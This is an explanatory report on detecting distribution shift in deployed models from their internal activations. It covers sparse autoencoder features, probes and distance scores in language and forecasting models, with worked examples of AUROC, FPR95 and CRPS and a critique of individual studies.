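# Using a Model's Own Internal Features to Detect Distribution Shift in Deployment

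## What is a deployment shift monitor, and what can it read inside a model?

A deployment shift monitor is software that runs alongside a deployed machine-learning model. It raises an alarm when the model starts to receive inputs unlike those its operators tested it on, or starts to process ordinary inputs in an unusual way. Monitors can read the model's inputs, its outputs, or the numbers a neural network computes between the two. Some of these numbers respond to novelty, difficulty or abrupt change, so a monitor that reads them may detect a shift that doesn't show in the output.

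A bank might test a language model for its support chat on lost cards, transfer fees and exchange rates, and find that it does well. Some months later, customers begin to ask about a product that the model has no instructions for. It still answers fluently, and the probabilities it assigns to its words look much as they did before. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such probabilities can identify unsupported queries. It used Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' queries in 77 categories of intent, and treated 38 intents as supported and the other 39 as unsupported. Each query's confidence score was the highest probability in the output of Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. When one supported and one unsupported query were paired at random, the unsupported one had the lower score only about 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

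This is partly because of how a classifier computes its confidence. It turns raw class scores z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by the softmax rule, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and these add up to one over the classes it already has, with no option for "none of these". As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a cat-dog classifier may therefore label an airplane as a cat or a dog with high confidence if the picture contains something that separates cats from dogs. They tested 14 image classifiers with confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, and on average over 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed.

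A demand forecaster can fail in a way that is harder to notice. If sales jump to a new level and nobody retrains the model, its forecasts become persistently biased, a case that *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) analyses. A standard method for keeping the forecast's error bars reliable then has to widen them on both sides, even though the error is only on one side.

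Testing a model before release is not enough, because tests run in controlled settings and the traffic changes afterwards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is in at least partial operation. The report draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, and it lists detecting drift as an open challenge.

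### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the reference data its developers trained or approved it on. Formally, the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct outputs Y differs between the two. Inputs from the reference distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the reference data and far-OOD if they plainly differ from it.

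Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. For the bank, the equivalent is a customer who reports a lost card in slang. Under semantic shift, new kinds of input appear, such as a query about a service the assistant does not offer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines semantic shift as a change in the relation between input and target, but this report follows Li, Lu and colleagues, who define it as the arrival of classes the model never had.

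Researchers disagree about which of these should set off an alarm. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution because the classifier ought to cope with them, though often it doesn't. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. With typos in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though the right answers hadn't changed. An operator who wants to know when accuracy falls would want an alarm here, but one who only wants to catch unsupported requests would not. Operators have to decide which inputs should set off an alarm before they set up a monitor, because a monitor's score can't settle that question.

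The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) needs more care with language models, because their pretraining data is vast and outsiders mostly don't know what it contains. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found that companies were most opaque about their training data and computing power, and that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Suresh and colleagues concede that a true OOD dataset is hard to define for language models, so they trained a small model from scratch on children's stories without typos, which ensured that any typo was new to it.

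Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, uses a practical definition, under which an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it differs from the deployment's reference data, even if the model saw something similar in pretraining. In one of Saghir's tests, non-toxic conversations are the reference and toxic ones are OOD, though any large model has surely seen toxic text in pretraining. The label therefore depends on the deployment, so a question about a bank balance is in-distribution for the bank's assistant and OOD for a travel agent's, even if both run on the same model. Shift can also come from changes other than the wording of the inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the task rule, the prompt style, the tool interface and the safety policy among the things that can change after broad pretraining.

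### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights fixed in training, and passes on a new list. The list at a particular layer for a particular input is called an activation. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), then computes one activation per token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a query of 100 tokens produces about 13 million numbers before the first word of the answer. In transformers such as Llama, monitors usually read the residual stream, a vector (list of numbers) that each layer receives, adds to and passes on.

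Few of those numbers mean much on their own. Most research in this area assumes that a property of the input corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is such a direction, or sometimes a single unit, that responds to a particular property. To read a feature, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. A large sum indicates that the property is present. A network can hold more features than there are numbers in an activation, but the directions then overlap, which makes them hard to find by inspection.

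A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find them. It rewrites an activation x as a long list z of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b),  x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. The SAE that Suresh and colleagues used on Llama 3.1 8B turns 4,096 numbers into strengths for 65,536 features. A variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each input. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) use that variant in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. To name their features, they collected the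 25 training images that activated each one most strongly and had a vision-language model describe what the images share.

The feature names call for some caution. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights learn different sets of features, as Suresh and colleagues note from earlier work, although the two sets span much the same space. This matters more for a monitor built on a single named feature than for one that counts active features or measures reconstruction error, which doesn't depend on any one feature.

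### Three ways to read a monitor from activations

One approach is to monitor a feature that the model learned for its own task. A forecasting model has to detect a jump in a series to forecast well afterwards, and *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) reports change-detection features in the forecasting model Chronos. This kind of monitor needs no training set of anomalies, but someone has to find the feature using inputs with known changes and measure its usual level on normal traffic. Theaproach only covers changes that the model had to represent for its task, and the cat-dog classifier, for example, had no reason to learn a feature for airplanes.

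Another method is to measure how far a new activation lies from a store of reference activations. This score is ID-only, meaning it needs reference data but no examples of anomalies. The reference set can be small. Saghir uses 200 to 250 inputs and summarises each with nine numbers. The simplest version computes the average and spread of the reference activations, then scores each new input by its distance from the average, scaled by the spread. The weakness is that a deviation in any unusual direction raises the score, even if it is harmless.

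The bank queries show how much that can matter. Besides the unsupported queries, Li, Wang and colleagues prepared 500 paraphrases of supported ones. When they set the distance threshold to flag about 5% of supported traffic, the monitor flagged essentially all of the paraphrases and 18% of the unsupported queries. A language model wrote the paraphrases, so the distance may have reflected a machine-written style more than the rewording, but the result would be a problem for a bank either way.

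The remaining option is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of both normal and anomalous inputs. A linear probe computes σ(w·x + b), where w is a learned direction, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Labels let the probe ignore harmless directions and give more weight to informative ones, but they also make it dependent on the anomalies its builders had collected. In one comparison on Banking77, the probe of Li, Wang and colleagues caught 94% of the unsupported queries at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In another of their tests on the same kind of boundary between supported and unsupported queries, a linear probe caught 4%. They don't explain the gap, but it may arise because, as they note among their limitations, a probe's power depends on how well its training anomalies represent later ones.

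Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work with all of these approaches. A monitor can follow one SAE feature, measure the distance between lists of feature strengths, or feed those lists to a probe. Computation is seldom the obstacle once the monitor is set up. Li, Wang and colleagues found that a pass through the model took 9.6 milliseconds, to which the probe added 1.5% and the distance score added 3.6%.

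### One input or a stream

An alarm on a single input helps the service decide how to handle that input. Li, Wang and colleagues describe an assistant that handles a shop's orders and returns and receives a request for medical advice. The service should refuse or reroute the request before generating an answer, so the monitor has to classify it immediately, from a single score.

A stream alarm concerns the traffic as a whole, and it can use evidence too weak to show that any single request is unusual. If a monitor flags 5% of normal requests, we would expect about 50 flags in 1,000. A count of 120 means that something has changed, even if nobody can tell which of the 120 requests are the new kind. The distance score flagged only 18% of the unsupported bank queries individually, but a running test on the sequence of flags raised a stream alarm in 76% of trials. Every query in those trial streams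 was unsupported, whereas real traffic would mix a few such queries into many normal ones.

A stream alarm is delayed because the evidence takes time to build up. A forecaster has little alternative, because one unusual day of sales could be an outlier or the start of a new level, and the forecaster has to see whether sales return to normal over the following days to tell which.

### AUROC and FPR95

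Two figures dominate the research literature on detection. Suppose a monitor gives an anomaly score to 20 supported and 20 unsupported queries, with these invented results:

| Anomaly score | Supported queries | Unsupported queries |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 16 |
| 70 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. Pairing each of the 20 unsupported queries with each of the 20 supported ones gives 400 pairs. Each of the 16 unsupported queries at 50 outscores 19 supported ones, for 304 wins. Each of the three at 20 outscores ten, for another 30, and the one at 5 outscores none. The AUROC is therefore 334/400, or 0.835. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The 47% for output confidence on the bank queries was an AUROC of 0.47.

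Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, which can happen even when the activations contain the right information. Saghir computed the same nine numbers for a set of hateful and ordinary tweets. A probe on those numbers reached 0.644, while distance from the ordinary tweets reached 0.444. Claims about internal monitors therefore come in three strengths, each needing its own evidence: that a feature exists, that it separates two datasets, and that a score made from it works as an alarm.

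FPR95 describes a single threshold, but papers define it in opposite directions, so the same monitor and data can give two different values. Karmacharya and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of normal inputs pass, then report the share of anomalies that also pass. In the table, 19 of the 20 supported queries pass if the alarm sounds above 30. Four of the 20 unsupported queries also pass, so FPR95 is 20%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold so that 95% of anomalies are caught, then reports the share of normal inputs that set off the alarm. To catch 19 of the 20 unsupported queries, the alarm must sound at 20 or above. Ten of the 20 supported queries also set it off, so FPR95 is 50%.

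Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both versions of FPR95 in the literature, and some papers that don't specify which they use. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) proposes separate names: FPR95-ID when the true positive rate held at 95% is for normal inputs, and FPR95-OOD when it is for anomalies. Lower is better in both, and a detector no better than chance scores about 95%.

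A deployed monitor has to use one threshold for all inputs, and neither figure measures how well a monitor works that way. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this on ODIN, a detector that uses an image classifier's output confidence. They set the threshold to pass 95% of ordinary images, then ran three unfamiliar datasets through the detector. ODIN missed 4% of the anomalies in one dataset, 11% in another, and 51% in a set of photographed house numbers, even though its AUROC on that set was 0.90.

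## Do forecasting models learn features that detect regime changes?

A regime change is a lasting change in how a series behaves, such as a jump in its level, a rise in its volatility or the start of a trend. Simple probes can recover information about such changes from a forecasting model's activations, but there is weaker evidence that any single feature works as a change detector.

Most of that evidence comes from Anurag Mishra's *Dissecting Chronos* (March 2026), which studies Chronos-T5-Large. This time series foundation model was pretrained on many kinds of series so that it can forecast new ones without further training. Chronos rescales a series and sorts its values into 4,096 bins, which turns the series into a string of tokens, much like text. An encoder of 24 layers, or blocks, processes the past values, and a decoder of 24 more produces the forecast.

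### Features in Chronos

Mishra trained a separate SAE at each of six points: encoder blocks 5, 11 and 23, two decoder blocks, and the point where the decoder receives the encoder's output. Each SAE turns an activation of 1,024 numbers into strengths for 8,192 features and keeps only the 64 strongest. To label the features, Mishra ran Chronos on synthetic series with known trends, cycles, jumps and noise, and correlated each feature's strength with those properties. Mishra labeled a feature "unknown" if none of its correlations exceeded a threshold.

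At encoder block 11, about halfway through the encoder, 1,024 features got the label "upward level shift", about 48% of the block's labelled features. Noise came next with 413 features, while seasonality had only 45. Mishra calls this layer a change-detection hub. The final encoder block, 23, has slightly more upward-shift features (1,097), but they make up only about 22% of its labelled features.

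Fewer than ten features at block 11 got the label for downward shifts, which is odd because a forecaster needs to handle a fall in sales as much as a rise. The 1,024 features may respond more to high recent values than to changes, or the labelling rule may favour one direction.

Across all six points, 82.8% of the features have no label, but many of these may rarely be active, which would make the missing labels less of a problem. At block 11, 25.8% of features got a label and only 23.3% were active at all, and the two figures are similarly close at blocks 5 and 23.

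### Removing features and measuring the error

A correlation can't show that the model uses a feature, so Mishra removed features and measured how much worse the forecasts became. The measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Chronos produces several sample forecasts for each future value, and CRPS compares the whole set with what actually happened:

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ · average |X − X′|

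Here y is the actual value, and X and X′ are independent samples from the same forecast. The first term is the average error of the samples. The second improves the score when the samples differ from each other, so an uncertain model scores better by spreading its samples than by putting them all on one wrong value.

Suppose sales turn out to be 12 and the samples are 8, 10, 10 and 12. Their average error is 2. The average distance between samples, over all pairs and counting each sample with itself, is 1.5. CRPS is the average error minus half that distance, or 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. If all four samples were 10, CRPS would be 2. Lower scores are better. For a single forecast value, CRPS is the absolute error.

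To remove a feature, Mishra set its strength to zero, rebuilt the activation from the remaining features, and put the result back into Chronos, which then finished the forecast. The test data was ETT, a public dataset of electricity transformer readings. Mishra made 392 single-feature removals across the three encoder blocks, and every one raised the error. In a separate test, Mishra removed features cumulatively, up to 64 at once.

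| Encoder block | Median rise in CRPS, one feature removed | Largest rise, one feature removed | CRPS as removals grow to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

Forecasts became far worse when Mishra removed 64 features at block 11, but improved slightly when the same number were removed at block 23, the final block. Mishra suggests that the final block holds features that help with other kinds of series in the pretraining data but make forecasts of transformer readings worse. Mishra concludes from the labels and the removals that Chronos relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns on this data.

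### Is the most important feature a change detector?

One problem with this conclusion is the baseline. In a larger run at block 23, Mishra removed 200 features one at a time, and the error rose by 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of only 0.03. It would be strange for 200 different features to matter almost equally. A likelier explanation is that the SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so each measured rise has two parts:

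measured rise = cost of inserting the SAE + cost of removing the feature

Inserting the SAE adds the same amount of error every time, which may account for nearly all of the 2.37. The cumulative test in the same run supports this, since removing up to 200 features together only moved the error from 3.59 to 3.58. Mishra defines the rise as the error after removal minus the "original" error, but doesn't say whether the original forecast also passes through the SAE. If it doesn't, the finding that all 392 removals did harm means little, because removing a useless feature would appear harmful too.

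Inserting an SAE's reconstruction into the model can lose a good deal of information. *TimeSAE*, which applies SAEs to the time-series model MOMENT, reports a reconstruction R² of 0.79, so the reconstruction misses about a fifth of the variance in the activations. In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) compare the forecast after each feature removal with the forecast from the complete SAE reconstruction, so that the error from insertion cancels out. Even so, they call the result a measure of sensitivity to one kind of intervention, not a causal effect.

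They also ran a controlled test on PatchTST, another transformer forecaster. They picked features that tracked measurable properties of the series, such as its slope, and paired each with a control feature that was active about as often but tracked those properties less well. For features shared across variables, removing the tracking feature moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing its control. This is better evidence that a forecaster uses such features, though a feature that tracks slope doesn't necessarily detect a jump.

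The error added by insertion can't explain the largest effect at block 11. Half of the removals there raised the error by 1.26 or less, so insertion alone is unlikely to add much more than that. That leaves a rise of about 37 from removing a single feature, number 4616. The forecast clearly depends on something in that layer, but the paper doesn't show that it detects change. Mishra doesn't report the feature's label, how often it is active, or whether removing it does more harm in series that contain a jump. Removing a feature that is active on every input, and that later layers need for routine processing, could raise the error just as much.

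The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Removing feature 4616 alone raised the error by 38.61, yet the total error was only 25.32 when Mishra removed 64 features together, apparently the same 64 that were also removed individually. The effects are evidently not additive, and part of the damage may occur because later layers receive an activation unlike their normal inputs.

Mishra also tested only 64 of the 8,192 features at block 11. These were chosen by the size of their directions in the SAE, not by their labels, and Mishra doesn't report how many were level-shift features. The tests used 256 stretches of one dataset and four sample forecasts each, which Mishra concedes is statistically limited. *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models* reports redundant components in the intermediate layers of several leading models, which is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck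 in the middle of the encoder.

### What probes recover

Probes also provide evidence, without relying on SAEs, that forecasting models encode information about changes. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, generated series of random noise with a jump of known size at a known time. They trained linear probes on each layer of Chronos and MOMENT to predict the jump's size and time. Level shifts were easy to recover from early layers, and information about the timing of a change became clearer in deeper ones. The probes did worse on series that combined two patterns, which is a concern because real series usually do.

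An operator could also look for jumps in the raw series, without examining the model's activations. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, compared the two approaches. They generated windows of 128 values that were either stable or contained a jump in the mean, a change in variance or a trend. They trained one linear classifier to identify the type of window from the activations of Chronos-2, a later version of Chronos, and another to identify it from simple statistics such as the average, the slope and the spread.

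The measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four types. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that are flagged). Random guessing would score about 0.25.

| Strength of the change | Chronos-2 activations | Simple statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.924 | 0.975 |
| Moderate | 0.680 | 0.617 |
| Weak | 0.396 | 0.384 |

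Simple statistics did better than the model's activations on strong changes, where the jumps were at least three times the size of the random noise. The activations did better on moderate changes. Both did poorly on weak changes, where many jumps were smaller than the noise, but in windows of 512 values the activations reached 0.643 against 0.503 for the simple statistics. Reading the activations therefore seems worthwhile mainly for subtle changes in long series, since a few averages are enough to catch large jumps.

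The choice of model also matters. With TOTEM, a third model that Choi and colleagues tested, the classifier soon mistook series with jumps for stable ones as the jumps got weaker.

### Change within a series and departure from the reference data

A change-detection feature compares two parts of the same series, but a shift monitor has to compare the series with the reference data. Either comparison can show a difference when the other shows none.

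Take a shop whose sales stay flat near 100 a day, except that they often jump to about 150 when a promotion starts. Its reference data contains many jumps like that, but no regular waves and no sales near 300. As a stand-in for a change-detection feature, subtract the average of the first four days from the average of the last four:

| Daily sales | Later average minus earlier average | Does the reference data contain series like this? |
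|---|---|---|
| 100, 102, 99, 101, 150, 149, 151, 150 | 49.5 | Yes |
| 100, 110, 120, 110, 100, 110, 120, 110 | 0 | No |
| 300, 302, 299, 301, 300, 301, 299, 300 | −0.5 | No |

The promotion is in-distribution but produces a large feature value, so an alarm on this feature would go off at every promotion. The wave is out-of-distribution, but it moves smoothly and both halves have the same average, so the feature stays at zero. Sales near 300 are also out-of-distribution, but the feature misses them because the jump happened before the window began. Chronos might miss that case altogether because it rescales each series before processing it, which makes a flat series at 300 look much like a flat series at 100.

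A real feature is more complicated than a difference of averages and might respond to the wave differently, so an operator would have to check its response on the reference data. The operator could also use the feature for a stream alarm. If jumps appeared in 10% of reference windows but 40% of current ones, that would be a shift even if each jump resembled those in the reference data.

*Dissecting Chronos* doesn't test either kind of monitoring. Mishra didn't measure how often the features were active on normal and shifted data, set an alarm threshold, or count false alarms.

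### Hidden states as detectors

Other researchers have looked for anomalies using the hidden states (activations) of time-series models, but they used whole activation vectors rather than a single feature that detects change. Their results depend heavily on what they compare the activations with.

Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested Google's forecasting model TimesFM on 11 days of data from a water treatment plant, the last four of which included faults. They first looked at the forecast error, which is computed from the model's output rather than its hidden states. The error rose sharply when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell to almost zero in between. Once the model's input of 100 values lay entirely inside the anomaly, TimesFM forecast the faulty behaviour as accurately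 as normal operation. Sharp movements during normal operation also caused brief spikes in the error, just as promotions would at the shop.

They then collected the activations from every transformer block and trained an isolation forest on those from normal operation. An isolation forest splits data at random and treats points that quickly end up alone as outliers. It reached an F1 of 0.480, compared with 0.218 for random flagging and 0.833 for a simple method with no neural network. That method finds the main patterns of variation across the seven normal days and measures how poorly they reproduce each new reading. Those patterns stay fixed, so a long fault remains unusual for as long as it lasts. Uray and colleagues conclude that TimesFM is better suited to change-point detection (finding when a series changes) than to anomaly detection. They base this on the error spikes, but didn't measure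 how accurately the spikes locate changes.

*THEMIS* (Lorik, Sarveswaran and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result. The method compares Chronos activations with others from the same batch and flags the moments that least resemble the rest. On telemetry from a Mars rover mission, it reached an F1 of 78.8%, slightly above the best purpose-built detector tested. On one sensor from the water plant it reached 71.6%, but this version of F1 also gives credit for near misses, so the result isn't comparable with the 0.480 for TimesFM. Recall on that sensor was 99% and precision 56%, and a cruder score that caught practically everything reached an F1 of 70.1%, so the activations added little. The method also has no fixed reference, so it could miss a shift that affected a whole batch in the same way, because the batch's members would still resemble each other.

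*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (Toure, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does use a reference, which is each encoder's own training data. The encoders have a probability distribution over each weight instead of one fixed value. The method runs a series through an encoder several times with different sampled weights, measures how much the activations vary, and divides this by the variation on the training data. A ratio above 1 means that the encoder is less certain than it was on that data. A smooth, unfamiliar wave could raise the ratio even if the series has no jump.

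Toure and colleagues use the ratio to choose which of 17 encoders should process a new dataset. Across seven new datasets, the forecasts' 90% intervals contained the true value 89.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% when they chose encoders by the similarity of simple statistics. The ratio is evidently a useful indicator of how familiar a dataset is to an encoder, but choosing an encoder for a whole dataset is easier than detecting a shift in live data.

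Work on time-series classifiers gives some further support for comparing activations with reference data. In *TS-OOD*, Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on half the classes in each of 13 datasets and treated the other half as OOD. Both halves came from the same sensors, so a detector couldn't succeed merely by detecting differences in equipment. Most of the standard methods they tried were unreliable. The best results generally came from methods that modelled the hidden activations of the known classes and scored new inputs by how poorly their activations fitted that model.

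## Do models carry internal signals of unfamiliar inputs and likely errors?

Language models and robot policies compute internal signals that might serve as ready-made monitors, much as the change-detection features in Chronos might for a forecaster. Some of these signals respond to names the model has little information about, and others to hard problems, prompts that look like tests, or answers that are likely to be wrong. Researchers mostly studied them for other reasons, so few studies measured false alarms on ordinary traffic.

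### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models that are active almost only on names the model can recall facts about, and others active almost only on names it can't. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

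They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for unknown names is

s = (share of unknown names on which it is active) − (share of known names on which it is active)

A feature that was active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. Ferrando and colleagues computed this score for each of the four types of name and picked the feature with the highest minimum score, so it had to work on all four. They excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. The one they chose for unknown names in Gemma 2 2B is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented basketball player, and on altered names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

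One of their checks comes close to a real distribution shift. They collected 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often.

A feature like this could help the bank from the earlier example if customers began asking about a card launched after the model was trained. But "unknown" here means unknown from pretraining, not absent from the bank's reference data. Most customers' names are unknown to the model, so ordinary traffic could activate the feature all day. A question about Michael Jordan is out-of-distribution for a bank's support chat, but the name is familiar, so the feature would probably stay inactive. A stream alarm on how often the feature is active would avoid part of this problem.

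Refusing to answer whenever a name is unfamiliar could also be unfair. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which includes tests on the Polish model Bielik, warns that such a rule makes a service abstain more often on rarely mentioned entities.

### Do these features control refusals?

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features affect behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. On 100 questions about unknown names, steering with the unknown-name feature raised refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to almost 100%. When they changed the weights so that no part of the model could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply. Steering also made later layers attend less to the name, from which they normally retrieve the facts.

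*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstentions rose from 132 to 316. The result without steering matters more for a monitor, because the model answered 268 questions about names it had no facts on. Its refusals missed most of the unknown names, so a separate detector could help.

The steering results are weaker evidence that the feature controls refusals in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues applied a push about twice as large as the activation itself, which may have effects that the feature never has at its usual strength.

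A 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku traced a related mechanism in more detail. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features and familiar names suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find a record of him, but it answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan. Strengthening the features for known answers made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, but strengthening the unknown-name features didn't make it refuse the question about Jordan.

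*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in the activations that separated fake entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward, but steering with it barely changed the model's behaviour. The direction that did produce refusals was only a weak detector. This isn't a problem in itself for a monitor, which only has to read the activations. But fake names may be easier to detect than obscure real ones, so an operator shouldn't expect a perfect AUROC on live traffic.

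### Familiar names with wrong answers

A feature for familiar names can be active even when the model can't answer the question correctly. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some of its features for familiar names were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how much this type of error matters. They put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the name in the question. They measured this dependence by blocking the model's attention to the name and recording how much its output probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Their example is a model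 that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often appear together in its training data.

For Llama, existing detection methods reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors without such an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Part of this gap arises because Cheang and colleagues put the errors that the model processes most like correct answers into the associated group. But other measurements support them. Activations for the names in associated errors were about as large as those for correct answers, while those for the other errors were smaller.

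Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's wrong answers overall, but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views. Users presumably ask about popular subjects more often, so a test full of obscure names would overstate how well a monitor works in practice.

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers directly. They read the activations just before the answer in the chat model Gemma 2B, excluding questions the model refused to answer. The best feature separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.732. It was also highly active on news reports such as those saying the cause of a fire was still under investigation. At the bank, it might respond to an ordinary query, such as a customer reporting an unknown charge.

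Probes perform better than single features but need labelled examples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), linear probes on long answers reached an AUROC above 0.85. A version that also makes small trained adjustments to the model's weights reached at least 0.89, but at a false-alarm rate of 10% it caught only about two-thirds of the invented entities. At that rate, a long answer with 50 correct entities would get about five false flags.

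### Sparser activations on harder problems

The signals so far depend on particular directions. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, instead measured how evenly an activation spreads over all its numbers. They used the last hidden state, which is the activation at the final layer for the last token of the prompt. Their main measure is Top-k Energy:

Top-k Energy = (sum of squares of the largest k% of the numbers) / (sum of squares of all the numbers)

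"Largest" ignores the sign. Take two invented activations of ten numbers each, with k set to 10%, so that only the single largest number counts:

| Activation | Largest square | Sum of all squares | Top-10% Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −2, 2, 2, −2, 1, 1, 1, −1, 1 | 9 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 5, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25 | 30 | 0.83 |

The second activation is sparser because one number holds most of the total. Doubling every number in an activation would leave its score unchanged.

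Jin and colleagues found that harder inputs produce sparser last hidden states. They ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems at five levels of difficulty. Three measures of sparsity, including Top-10% Energy, each had a correlation with difficulty level above 0.89 in absolute value.

Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy on individual examples and clear only across datasets. They probably computed the 0.89 from the average sparsity of each level, which removes most of the variation between problems. They also tested 10,000 problems from a larger set and report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹. With that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to give such a p-value, yet it explains only about 5% of the variation. Sparsity would be of little use to a monitor that had to judge one question at a time. Averages over a stream of questions would be more reliable.

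Length is another problem. When Jin and colleagues increased the context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the last hidden state became sparser. They count long context as a kind of difficulty, which is reasonable for their purposes, but an operator monitoring sparsity would get alarms whenever customers pasted in long documents. Sparsity also rose when they increased the number of answer options in multiple-choice questions from 10 to 15 and then 20, but the extra options made the prompts longer too.

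To find the source of the effect, the researchers trained small models from scratch on synthetic facts. The effect appeared consistently only in the largest model, which had 1.34 billion parameters. After 2,500 training steps, that model's Top-5% Energy was 29.6% on memorised facts and 30.1% on unfamiliar combinations of rules, while its accuracy was 81% on the former and 38% on the latter. During training, its Top-5% Energy rose from about 27.5% to nearly 32%, then fell back to about 28%. Top-5% Energy can therefore differ much more between two versions of a model than between easy and hard inputs, so an operator would have to reset any threshold after each update.

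We also can't tell from the word "sparse" alone whether an alarm should react to high values or low ones. Suresh and colleagues found that unfamiliar inputs activate more features. When they put a typo in every word, their small GPT-2 model used nearly 30% more SAE features than on clean text. This result and Jin and colleagues' can both be right, because Suresh and colleagues counted SAE features in a middle layer, while Jin and colleagues measured the raw numbers in the last one. An activation can have most of its energy in a few numbers and still need many SAE features to describe it.

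Jin and colleagues propose using sparsity to choose worked examples for a prompt, a use that tolerates some noise in the measure. They sort the examples by sparsity and include those that match the new problem's difficulty. On MATH-500, this gave 76.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for an existing selection method, a difference of seven problems. They ran their main experiments without step-by-step reasoning because the effect was less stable with it, which limits how far the results apply to models that reason before they answer.

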